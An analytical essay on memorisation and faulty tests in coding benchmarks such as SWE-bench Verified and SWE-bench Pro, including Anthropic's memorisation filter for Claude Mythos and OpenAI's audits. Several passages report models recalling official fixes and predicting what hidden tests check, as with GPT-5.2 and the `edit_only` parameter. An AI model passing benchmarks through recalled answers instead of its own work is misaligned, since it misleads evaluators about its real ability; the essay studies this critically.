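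The tests for SymPy task 18199 cover bugs that the issue doesn't mention. SymPy is a Python library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function sometimes misses zero as an answer. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the issue but failed the tests for the other two.

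The problem in Pylint task 4551 is a name. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and includes a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can label a value with its type, as in `a: str = None`. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores these labels and asks for something like `a : String` in the diagram.

The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file begins by importing it. Suppose a model writes a function that reads the labels correctly but calls it `read_type_hint`. When Python loads the test file, it can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before running any of the tests. The model fails even if its diagrams are exactly what the user wanted.

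A model can't work out the name `get_annotation` by reasoning about the bug, because the developers could have chosen many others. It could guess the name, which is a fairly natural choice. Otherwise it must have seen it, most likely in a later version of Pylint.

A pass on this task is therefore evidence of exposure. Suppose a model that remembers the fix passes 90% of the time, and a model that has never seen it passes 3% of the time by guessing the name. A single pass then multiplies the odds of recall by 30, which would raise an initial probability of 50% to about 97%. A pass on the Django username task hardly changes the odds, because a capable model will pass it whether or not it has seen the fix.

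A model could have learned `get_annotation` from Pylint's current source code without seeing the pull request or the SWE-bench task. It would still have had information unavailable to a developer working from the issue at the time.

Django task 14725 is a similar case, in which GPT-5.2 recalled the `edit_only` parameter. This parameter lets a web form change existing records without adding new ones. The tests use it, although the issue does not explicitly require it. GPT-5.2 associated the parameter with Django 4.1 or 4.2, but it was working on a development version of 4.1, so it inferred that the parameter might not exist yet. It decided to add the parameter and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

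When the issue was opened, the release notes did not yet mention `edit_only`. The model used its knowledge of the project's later history to work out what the tests would check.

OpenAI gives this as an example from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. It quotes the model's reasoning for only one of them, so we don't know how many of the other passes came from recall rather than good guesses. Even if all 31 came from recall, they would account for only 6.2 percentage points of the model's benchmark score.

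These passes count as inflation, since the model would probably have failed without exposure, but they don't necessarily exaggerate its skill. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` may also be able to read type labels by itself. In that case, recall only kept an unfair test from failing a capable model. The test is still unfair to an equally skilled model that doesn't know the name.

### How often passing depends on unstated details

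Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched all of SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's issue and tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. They flagged a task if both models answered no. Among tasks that people had already reviewed, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without.

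It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard passed an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks could be harder, which would explain some of this gap, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests. They then ran 2,186 patches that had failed the original versions, and 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete. So the 61% probably includes some bad patches, but also many good ones.

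Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent that passes a flagged task has guessed the missing details, inferred them from the codebase or recalled them. The leading systems pass an average of 31% of the 117 flagged tasks, which is about 36 passes, or 7 points of the overall score. Recall of unstated details on these tasks can therefore have added at most 7 points to their average score, and part of that must come from guesses and inferences.

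In one flagged task, Pylint 4661, recall would have helped but apparently didn't happen. The issue is a request to stop saving data in `~/.pylint.d`, with a suggestion to use a place under `~/.local/share`. The official fix uses the computer's cache folder, and the tests pass only if a patch does the same. None of the 30 systems passed, but all 30 patches passed the loosened tests. If these systems had been reproducing official patches whenever they could, at least a few should have chosen the cache folder. They may have remembered the fix and followed the issue anyway, which is what a user would want.

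SWE-bench Pro has the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's advice to use it. Repairing these tasks helps show whether models failed because they lacked skill or information. One task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the tests require the program to use the folder name without its `.app` ending, which the original instructions did not mention. No system tested on the old version solved the task, but all five solved it after the benchmark's maintainers added the missing detail.

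*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports 18 tasks like this, which every system failed before the maintainers corrected the instructions. All the leading systems now solve 15 of them. Some of the later systems were newer models, but the main obstacle seems to have been a sentence or two of missing information. A model that had memorised the official fix would already have had that information.

### Tests that accept faulty code

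Weak tests were a problem in coding benchmarks before SWE-bench. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined HumanEval. In one of its problems, the model must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep its contents in order. The program passed because the benchmark's few examples happened to come out in the right order.

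Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that writes more tests. ChatGPT generated difficult inputs, and the tool made many small changes to them, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. It then ran the code being tested and the reference solution on each input and compared their outputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests. Pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts the models had, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT now scored higher.

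This method treats the reference solution as correct, so a model that reproduces it exactly will pass no matter how many inputs the tool generates, while a model that writes its own program has to handle each input correctly. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. A memorised copy of a faulty solution could pass the original tests, and would keep passing new ones until somebody corrected the reference.

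Weak tests are common in SWE-bench too. The fix for Django task 11276 has to change a function that makes special characters safe to display on a web page. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports that the code that turns web addresses into links also needs to change, but that the tests check only the function. A patch that leaves out the second change breaks the links and still passes.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) took 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent that had passed the original SWE-bench tests and compared them with the official fixes. They judged 12.75% of the patches incorrect and 14.74% incomplete, and another 3.59% changed the wrong files or functions. For about another third, the issue or the comments below it included the solution. One SymPy issue, for example, contained the exact code of the official fix.

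After removing all these patches, they counted only 91 as properly solved, which lowered the agent's pass rate on the full benchmark to 3.97%. That is too harsh, because it treats incorrect patches, which should not have passed, the same as patches copied from the issue, which may be perfectly good and which a human developer could also have copied. When the solution is in the issue, recall also adds little, because the model can read the answer either way. These tasks are a poor measure of how well the model can find a solution by itself, but memorisation is not the cause.

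Aleithan and colleagues treat the comments on an issue as part of the model's input, but in the set-up that OpenAI describes, the model gets only the original issue and the code. In that case, a fix posted in a later comment can help only a model that was trained on the discussion.

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary for newer systems. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests designed to catch plausible mistakes, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.78%. The top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

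Whether all of these patches were wrong depends on what the issue required. Yu and colleagues' main example is Django task 10973, which asks for a different way of passing a password to a database program. The official fix first converts the password to text, in case someone has entered it as a number. Twenty-five patches left out this step and passed the original tests, but they fail the new ones, which use a numerical password. A careful developer might well have thought to include the conversion, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numbers. A model that had memorised the official fix would have included the conversion without needing to work out why it was necessary.

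The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 that were too strict because they had requirements specific to the official fix. They corrected these before reporting their results, but the errors show that an attempt to catch bad code can easily produce another test that rewards recall.

### Would the project's maintainers accept the code?

Whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch is a stricter standard than any test. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents and 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers did not know which were which. The projects had accepted the human fixes years earlier, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them, so METR scored the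 models relative to that figure. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Not all of the rejected patches were broken. The maintainers rejected some because they did not fix the bug or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests are not meant to measure. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

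METR did not look for recall, but its results bear on the claim that reproduced code is harmless. An exact copy of the human fix would presumably have had about the same 68% chance of acceptance as the original. Before any adjustment, maintainers accepted only a third to a half as many AI patches as passed the tests. The passing patches therefore can't all have been copies of the official fixes, and maintainers would have accepted copies more often than what the models wrote. For someone who only wants a particular bug fixed, a recalled official patch may be the best result.

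METR also found little sign of overly strict tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed patch on only one issue. This seems to conflict with the audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu. But the sample is small, and the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes, so they could easily have rejected a patch that worked. METR's sample may also have included more failures by older models, which were more likely to be real mistakes. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, and Aggarwal and Hu retested patches from the leading systems.

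### What better tests would settle

Better tests would remove part of the dispute. In the inflation formula, e(r − g), hidden requirements lower g, the pass rate without recall, because a model that hasn't seen the fix will usually fail however skilled it is. Suppose a model has memorised the fixes for 20 such tasks in a benchmark of 500, and passes 90% of them instead of 10%. Recall then adds 20/500 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 3.2 points, to its score. If the evaluators stated the missing requirements and the model could then pass 80% of those 20 tasks without recall, recall would add only 0.4 points.

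Making weak tests stricter can increase how much recall adds to a model's score. Suppose a model recalls the official fixes for 100 of the 500 tasks and passes 95 of those 100. Without recall it would have passed 80, some of them with incomplete patches that the tests failed to catch, so recall adds 3 percentage points to its overall score. New tests that catch those patches might reduce the 80 to 65. The official fixes still pass, so recall now adds 6 points, even though the benchmark measures correctness more accurately.

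SWE-bench Pro's maintainers had to balance these problems when they repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions left out, they added the behaviour to the instructions. A second engineer, who had not seen the official fix, then had to solve the task from the new text alone. If a test checked how the developers happened to have written their code, the maintainers dropped the task, because explaining the requirement would have given away the solution.

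For *E2E-SWE*, the benchmark of whole projects, engineers made sure that every tested behaviour was either stated in the specification or standard practice. A model that reviewed the failures in 744 attempts attributed failures to the task in only 29 (3.9%), and ignoring those failures would have changed the result of just 16 attempts. Yet some Claude models reproduced long stretches of the original projects on this benchmark. The fair tests did not stop them from using memorised code, and did not need to if the benchmark was meant to measure only whether the finished software worked.

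The disagreement about prediction remains. The tests for Django's username task are fair because they accept any pattern that allows and refuses the right names. In Song's experiment, Claude's patches for this task were correct and passed in all five attempts. Better tests could not have shown whether Claude had remembered the fix or copied the suggestion in the issue, or whether it would have found a similar bug in a private codebase with no suggestion to follow. They also would not show how much lost recall contributed to the lower pass rates on the disguised projects in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*.

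## Comparisons between models, and how laboratories report memorised tasks

Most people who look up a benchmark score want to know which model is better, so recall matters to them mainly if it changes the order. The order usually stays the same if both models have memorised the same tasks and gain about equally from them. Suppose that, without exposure, model A would pass 350 of 500 tasks (70%) and model B 340 (68%). If both memorise the same 100 fixes, recall might raise A to 75% and B to 73.4%.

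If A's developer had taken more care to keep the benchmark out of the training data, A might have memorised only 40 of the fixes. It would then pass 38 of those 40 tasks, instead of the 28 it would pass without memorisation, for a total of 360 passes, or 72%. B would still have 73.4%, so the more careful developer's model would come second. B would also win if both models had memorised all 100 fixes but A made little use of them.

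Memorisation changes the order of two models only when the difference in how much it inflates their scores is larger than the real gap between them, so a large lead is less likely to be misleading than a small one. To explain a lead of 13 points on 500 tasks, memorisation must have given the leading model about 65 more passes than the other model. The best-documented dispute about memorised coding tasks concerns a lead of that size.

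### Anthropic's memorisation filter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, gives it 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also scored higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro (77.8% against 53.4%) and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages (87.3% against 77.8%).

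Anthropic tries to remove benchmark material from its training data, but still saw signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks. To find out whether memorisation explained the lead, it had a Claude model compare each patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the patch was memorised. The model looked for distinctive comments and for copied code where a programmer could have written something else. Anthropic instructed it to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A simpler, rule-based check looked for substantial copying of comments.

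Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos and two older Claude models. If any attempt scored above a chosen threshold, Anthropic dropped that task for all three models and recalculated the pass rates on the rest, repeating this for thresholds across the whole range. At 0.7, its reference setting, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic reports a substantial lead for Mythos at every threshold, though the results become erratic once fewer than about 30 tasks are left.

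Anthropic concludes from this that memorisation is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement, and a page later that it does not explain the improvement at all. The first conclusion is much easier to defend than the second.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether a model passed because of recall. Mythos worked out a solution, built it and tested it, then seemed to remember the official patch and submitted a version with the same helper functions. If its first version would have passed, Mythos didn't need recall, and dropping the task removes a fair success. If the tests required those helper functions, it did need recall. The final patch is the same in both cases, so the only way to find out is to run the tests on the first version.

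### Could a poor detector give the same result?

Removing memorised tasks can leave a model's score almost unchanged even when recall had inflated it, because the removed tasks are not counted as failures. Suppose a new model would pass 420 of 500 tasks without exposure, but recalls the fixes for another 50 and scores 94%. An older model passes 400, none of them among those 50, and scores 80%. A perfect filter removes the 50 tasks for both models. The new model then passes 420 of 450, or 93.3%, although recall had raised its score by 10 points. The older model rises to 88.9%, and the lead falls from 14 points to 4.4, close to the 4 points it would have been without recall. A steady pass rate for Mythos after filtering is therefore no evidence against memorisation, and the useful test is whether its lead over older models shrinks.

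A programmer known as kmdupr33 published a simulation, *anthropic-error*, that challenges Anthropic's analysis. In it, "Opus" passes about 80% of 500 imaginary tasks. "Mythos" passes the same tasks and half of those Opus failed, and all of these extra passes get higher memorisation scores. Its entire 10-point lead therefore comes from suspect tasks. Yet when the program filters by memorisation score, Mythos stays about 9 points ahead at every threshold.

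This happens because the program filters each model by its own memorisation scores. As the threshold falls, it removes the suspect tasks from Mythos's results but leaves many of them in Opus's, where they count as failures. Anthropic instead dropped flagged tasks for every model. The table shows the average lead under each method, calculated from the program's settings.

| Threshold | Lead when each model has its own filter | Lead when both models keep the same tasks |
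|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (nothing removed) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.15 | 8.9 points | 0 |

With Anthropic's method, the simulated lead more than halves at a threshold of 0.7 and eventually vanishes. But the real lead on SWE-bench Verified, initially 13.1 points, never fell below 9.6. The simulation therefore doesn't show that memorisation alone could have produced Anthropic's result.

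Anthropic's results match the corrected simulation in one respect. As Anthropic loosens the filter and suspect tasks return, Mythos's pass rate stays roughly level while the older models' rates fall. Anthropic accepts that this is consistent with Mythos having memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve.

The general concern behind the simulation is also still valid. If the auditor's scores had nothing to do with recall, the filter would remove tasks more or less at random, and any lead would remain, whatever its cause. Mythos passed about 65 more SWE-bench Verified tasks than Opus 4.6. At a threshold of 0.7, between 425 and 460 tasks remained, and Mythos led by 9.6 points on those, or 41 to 44 tasks. If recall explained the entire lead, the auditor must have missed it on every attempt at more than 60% of the tasks that Mythos won by recall.

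That is possible. The auditor compares text, so it could miss a fix that Mythos memorised in outline but wrote differently. It could also miss cases where Mythos memorised only one crucial detail, such as the name of a function that the tests import. Because the auditor discounts obvious overlap, it is also likely to give a low score to a memorised copy of the two-line Django username fix. This last error matters less here, since Opus 4.6 can probably solve such easy tasks too, and they add nothing to Mythos's lead.

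Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but gives no error rates. It could estimate the false alarm rate by running the auditor on bugs fixed after the models' training data ended, where every flag would be a mistake. It could estimate how often the auditor misses recalled fixes by training a small model on a known set of fixes and seeing how many the auditor catches. Without these figures, it is hard to rule out the claim that the auditor missed 60% of cases, although that would be a poor result for a detector that could compare several attempts at each task with the official fix.

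### When correct answers look copied

The filter also has a selection effect. A patch that closely matches the reference solution nearly always passes, so the auditor mostly flags tasks that at least one model solved and keeps the tasks that no model solved.

Removing every task flagged for either model can widen the gap between their scores even when neither has memorised anything. Suppose two models both solve 400 of 500 tasks, the newer one alone solves 70, the older one alone solves 5, and neither solves the other 25. They score 94% and 81%. Suppose also that the auditor has a 6% chance of wrongly flagging each solution. Tasks that both models solved have two chances of being flagged, so the filter removes about 47 of those 400 but only about 4 of the 70. On the remaining tasks the models score 93.4% and 79.8%, so the newer model's lead grows from 13 points to 13.6.

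This example suggests that Anthropic's filter is not conservative, although Anthropic describes it that way because it also removes tasks that the older models may have memorised. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos both passed a task, removing it takes one success from each and leaves fewer tasks, so Mythos's lead on the remaining tasks becomes slightly larger.

False alarms of this kind can't explain Anthropic's results, though. They would lower the older models' pass rates on the remaining tasks, but Anthropic found that those rates rose, so the flagged tasks were unusually hard for the older models. If the lead on SWE-bench Verified fell by the full 3.5 points, Mythos must have been 33 to 53 points ahead on the flagged tasks, depending on how many there were.

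The newer model may have such a large lead because it recalled the official fixes. Another possible explanation is that some tests accept only patches that closely resemble the official one. A model that inferred the hidden requirements from the surrounding code would then look as if it had copied the fix. Older models would fail these tasks more often, and the auditor would flag the newer model's successes.

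Mythos did very well on tasks with faulty tests. It failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged extremely difficult or impossible. It must also have passed at least 86 of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged for overly strict tests, or 74%, compared with an average of 31% for the 30 leading systems in their study. Better guesswork may explain part of this improvement, but recall of unstated details very likely contributed too. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing separate pass rates for these tasks.

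Other results make it unlikely that recall explains most of the lead. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos's training data ended, and Mythos scored 97.6% on it, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. A model that improved this much at mathematics may well have improved at programming too, although writing proofs and fixing bugs are different tasks. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis of public scores, puts the model a month or two ahead of the trend on many good benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. The extra month or so could come from memorised fixes or from a particular strength in coding. Memorisation probably added a few points to the lead on SWE-bench Verified, but more of the lead comes from real improvement.

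### OpenAI's change of benchmark

About six weeks before Anthropic published its analysis, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI ran an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development.

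OpenAI's audit showed that several models had memorised some of the fixes and that many difficult tasks had faulty tests, but it did not measure how much of any model's improvement came from exposure to the benchmark during training. Anthropic's filter is imperfect, but it addresses that question more directly.

One of SWE-bench's creators has defended the benchmark by arguing that all benchmarks eventually saturate and that a model scoring below 93.9% can still improve. This is a fair reason to keep using the benchmark for weaker models, since memorisation is unlikely to explain a very large gap between scores. The argument is less convincing for the best models, whose scores differ by a few tasks, and it doesn't address the complaint about faulty tests.

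Withdrawing the scores also makes rival models harder to compare. In June, R&D World (2026) published a table with no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table below combines some of R&D World's figures with those in Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 57.7% |
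| GPT-5.5 | not given | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 79.2% |

The large differences between models are consistent across the two benchmarks, but the small ones are not. Opus 5 solves two or three more tasks than Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified and about eight fewer on SWE-bench Pro. Gaps this small could easily come from chance or from slightly different exposure to the tasks in training.

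SWE-bench Pro draws its tasks from the history of public and private software projects, and they usually require larger changes than those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because its own audit had found less memorisation there, and *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score on it.

People soon argued about whether GPT-5.5's score of 58.6% was comparable with Claude Opus 4.7's 64.3%. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote in which Anthropic said that its screens had flagged some tasks for signs of memorisation, and that Opus 4.7 still improved on Opus 4.6 by a similar margin when those tasks were excluded. Anthropic did not say which tasks it had excluded or what the score was without them. OpenAI mentioned memorisation in its release note, but did not say whether GPT-5.5 showed signs of it.

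Nobody has shown that recall produced the lead over GPT-5.5, so the article goes too far in concluding that the lead is not real. But Anthropic's footnote doesn't show that the lead is real either, because it compares two Claude models. The lead of 5.7 points is about 42 of the 731 public tasks. Anthropic removed between 58 and 110 tasks when it filtered SWE-bench Pro for Mythos, so a difference in recall could conceivably be large enough to erase the lead.

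SWE Atlas, the set of newly written tasks by Raghavendra and colleagues, offers a rough check. Opus 4.7 solved 41.9% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 34.9%, which supports Anthropic's claim that the newer model is better. But GPT-5.4, which trails Opus 4.7 by 6.6 points on SWE-bench Pro, solved 43.5%. When both models used the same simple agent software, Opus 4.7 solved 38.9% and GPT-5.4 solved 38.0%. Each score has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the two models are effectively tied. Opus 4.7 may gain more from recall on SWE-bench Pro, or it may just be better at fixing bugs than at SWE Atlas's tasks, which involve answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising code.

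OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, after the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined the code, ran the tests and looked at how models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken. The 30% estimate that led OpenAI to retract its recommendation is based on these two counts.

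OpenAI said it made the retraction because tasks were faulty, and it offered no new evidence of memorisation. The faults also make the rise in scores harder to interpret. In the engineers' review, weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. About 25% had other problems, such as tests that required details the task didn't state. If those problems had made the tasks impossible, no model could have scored more than about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have found, guessed or remembered what some of these tests required.

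### New, private and rewritten tasks

An evaluator can avoid much of this argument by using tasks whose answers the model cannot have memorised. The simplest are those that appeared after its training data ended, as in LiveCodeBench's contest problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes research-level mathematics problems from June 2026, the month after the model's knowledge ends. Opus 5 scored 90.8% on them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7%.

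The set has only 49 problems, however, so the difference between the models is two problems. Anthropic published the card in July, which left less than two months for suitable problems to appear. Most developers who want hundreds of coding tasks will have to wait longer, and by then a newer model may have been trained on them. Comparing scores on different sets of dated tasks also requires assuming that the sets are equally hard.

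Commissioning new tasks avoids the wait. DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks that its developers wrote from scratch, and Opus 5 solved 68.8% of them. SWE Atlas has 284 tasks. Experienced engineers wrote the instructions, reference solutions and grading checklists, and three other experts then reviewed each task. Commissioning tasks is expensive, and it protects against memorisation only while the answers stay out of training data. Raghavendra and colleagues released their tasks publicly for other researchers to use, so later models may train on them.

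Private tasks stay useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test. OpenAI's score table for GPT-5.5 includes an internal coding benchmark, Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. The columns for Claude and Gemini are blank. The result is some evidence that the newer model is better than the older one, but it doesn't help readers choose between companies. Anthropic similarly supports its conclusion about Mythos by citing gains on internal benchmarks that no model has trained on, but it doesn't give the scores alongside its analysis.

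Private tasks can be used to compare models from different companies. The same OpenAI table has scores for Claude and Gemini on GDPval, a test of professional work with tasks that experts wrote privately. An independent organisation could run a private coding benchmark on every model in the same way, but it would have to send its tasks to each company's servers and rely on the companies not to train on them.

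Rewriting old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a test of how well models read scientific charts, after finding most of the questions and answers in its training data. It rewrote 100 items so that the answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a graph instead of the second-highest. Mythos, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the new versions, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation was unlikely to have made a meaningful difference.

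That is reasonable evidence, but there is no obvious reason why changing a question should improve a model's score. The new items may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small benefit from recall. A similar test on SWE-bench would take more work. Disguising the project instead, as SchrodingerRepo does, may make the task harder for reasons unrelated to recall.

Anthropic tried to measure how much of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos could answer from memory by switching off its search tools and extended reasoning. Mythos still scored 24.0%. Some of its answers came from long chains of deduction, so Anthropic also looked only at short responses, of which 15.1% were correct. It treats this as a better upper limit on memorisation. Memorisation probably inflated the benchmark score by even less, because Mythos scored 86.9% with search and would have found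 many of those answers anyway.

Anthropic left out a fourth benchmark, MMMU-Pro, whose questions involve images. Many of the images were in the training data, and few of the questions were easy to rewrite, so Anthropic decided it couldn't determine the effect of contamination. One could make a similar case for leaving out SWE-bench Verified, but Anthropic had a filter for that benchmark and trusted it enough to publish the scores.

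By July 2026 Anthropic was publishing less about its memorisation screen. The Opus 5 system card reports 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro without describing a memorisation screen, and it has no separate contamination section like the Mythos card's. Anthropic may still have run the screen. In April it had said that SWE-bench Pro had no public leakage of the answers, although its own auditor had found signs of memorisation there. In July it corrected this description, calling the leakage "reduced".

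The Opus 5 card also includes ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a working program and its documentation and must rebuild the source code. The programs include SQLite, a widely used database whose code is public. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests in its first session and 93% after five. Anthropic presents this as a strong measure of coding over long sessions and doesn't discuss recall. However, *E2E-SWE* found that Opus 5 sometimes reproduced long stretches of public projects when it built software from a specification.

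Anthropic could make its SWE-bench scores much easier to check by publishing the patches, the auditor's score for each one and the list of flagged tasks. Outsiders could then test the auditor for mistakes and see how Opus 5 did on tasks with faulty tests. If OpenAI and Google published their models' patches too, researchers could apply one filter to all of them and drop the same tasks for every company.
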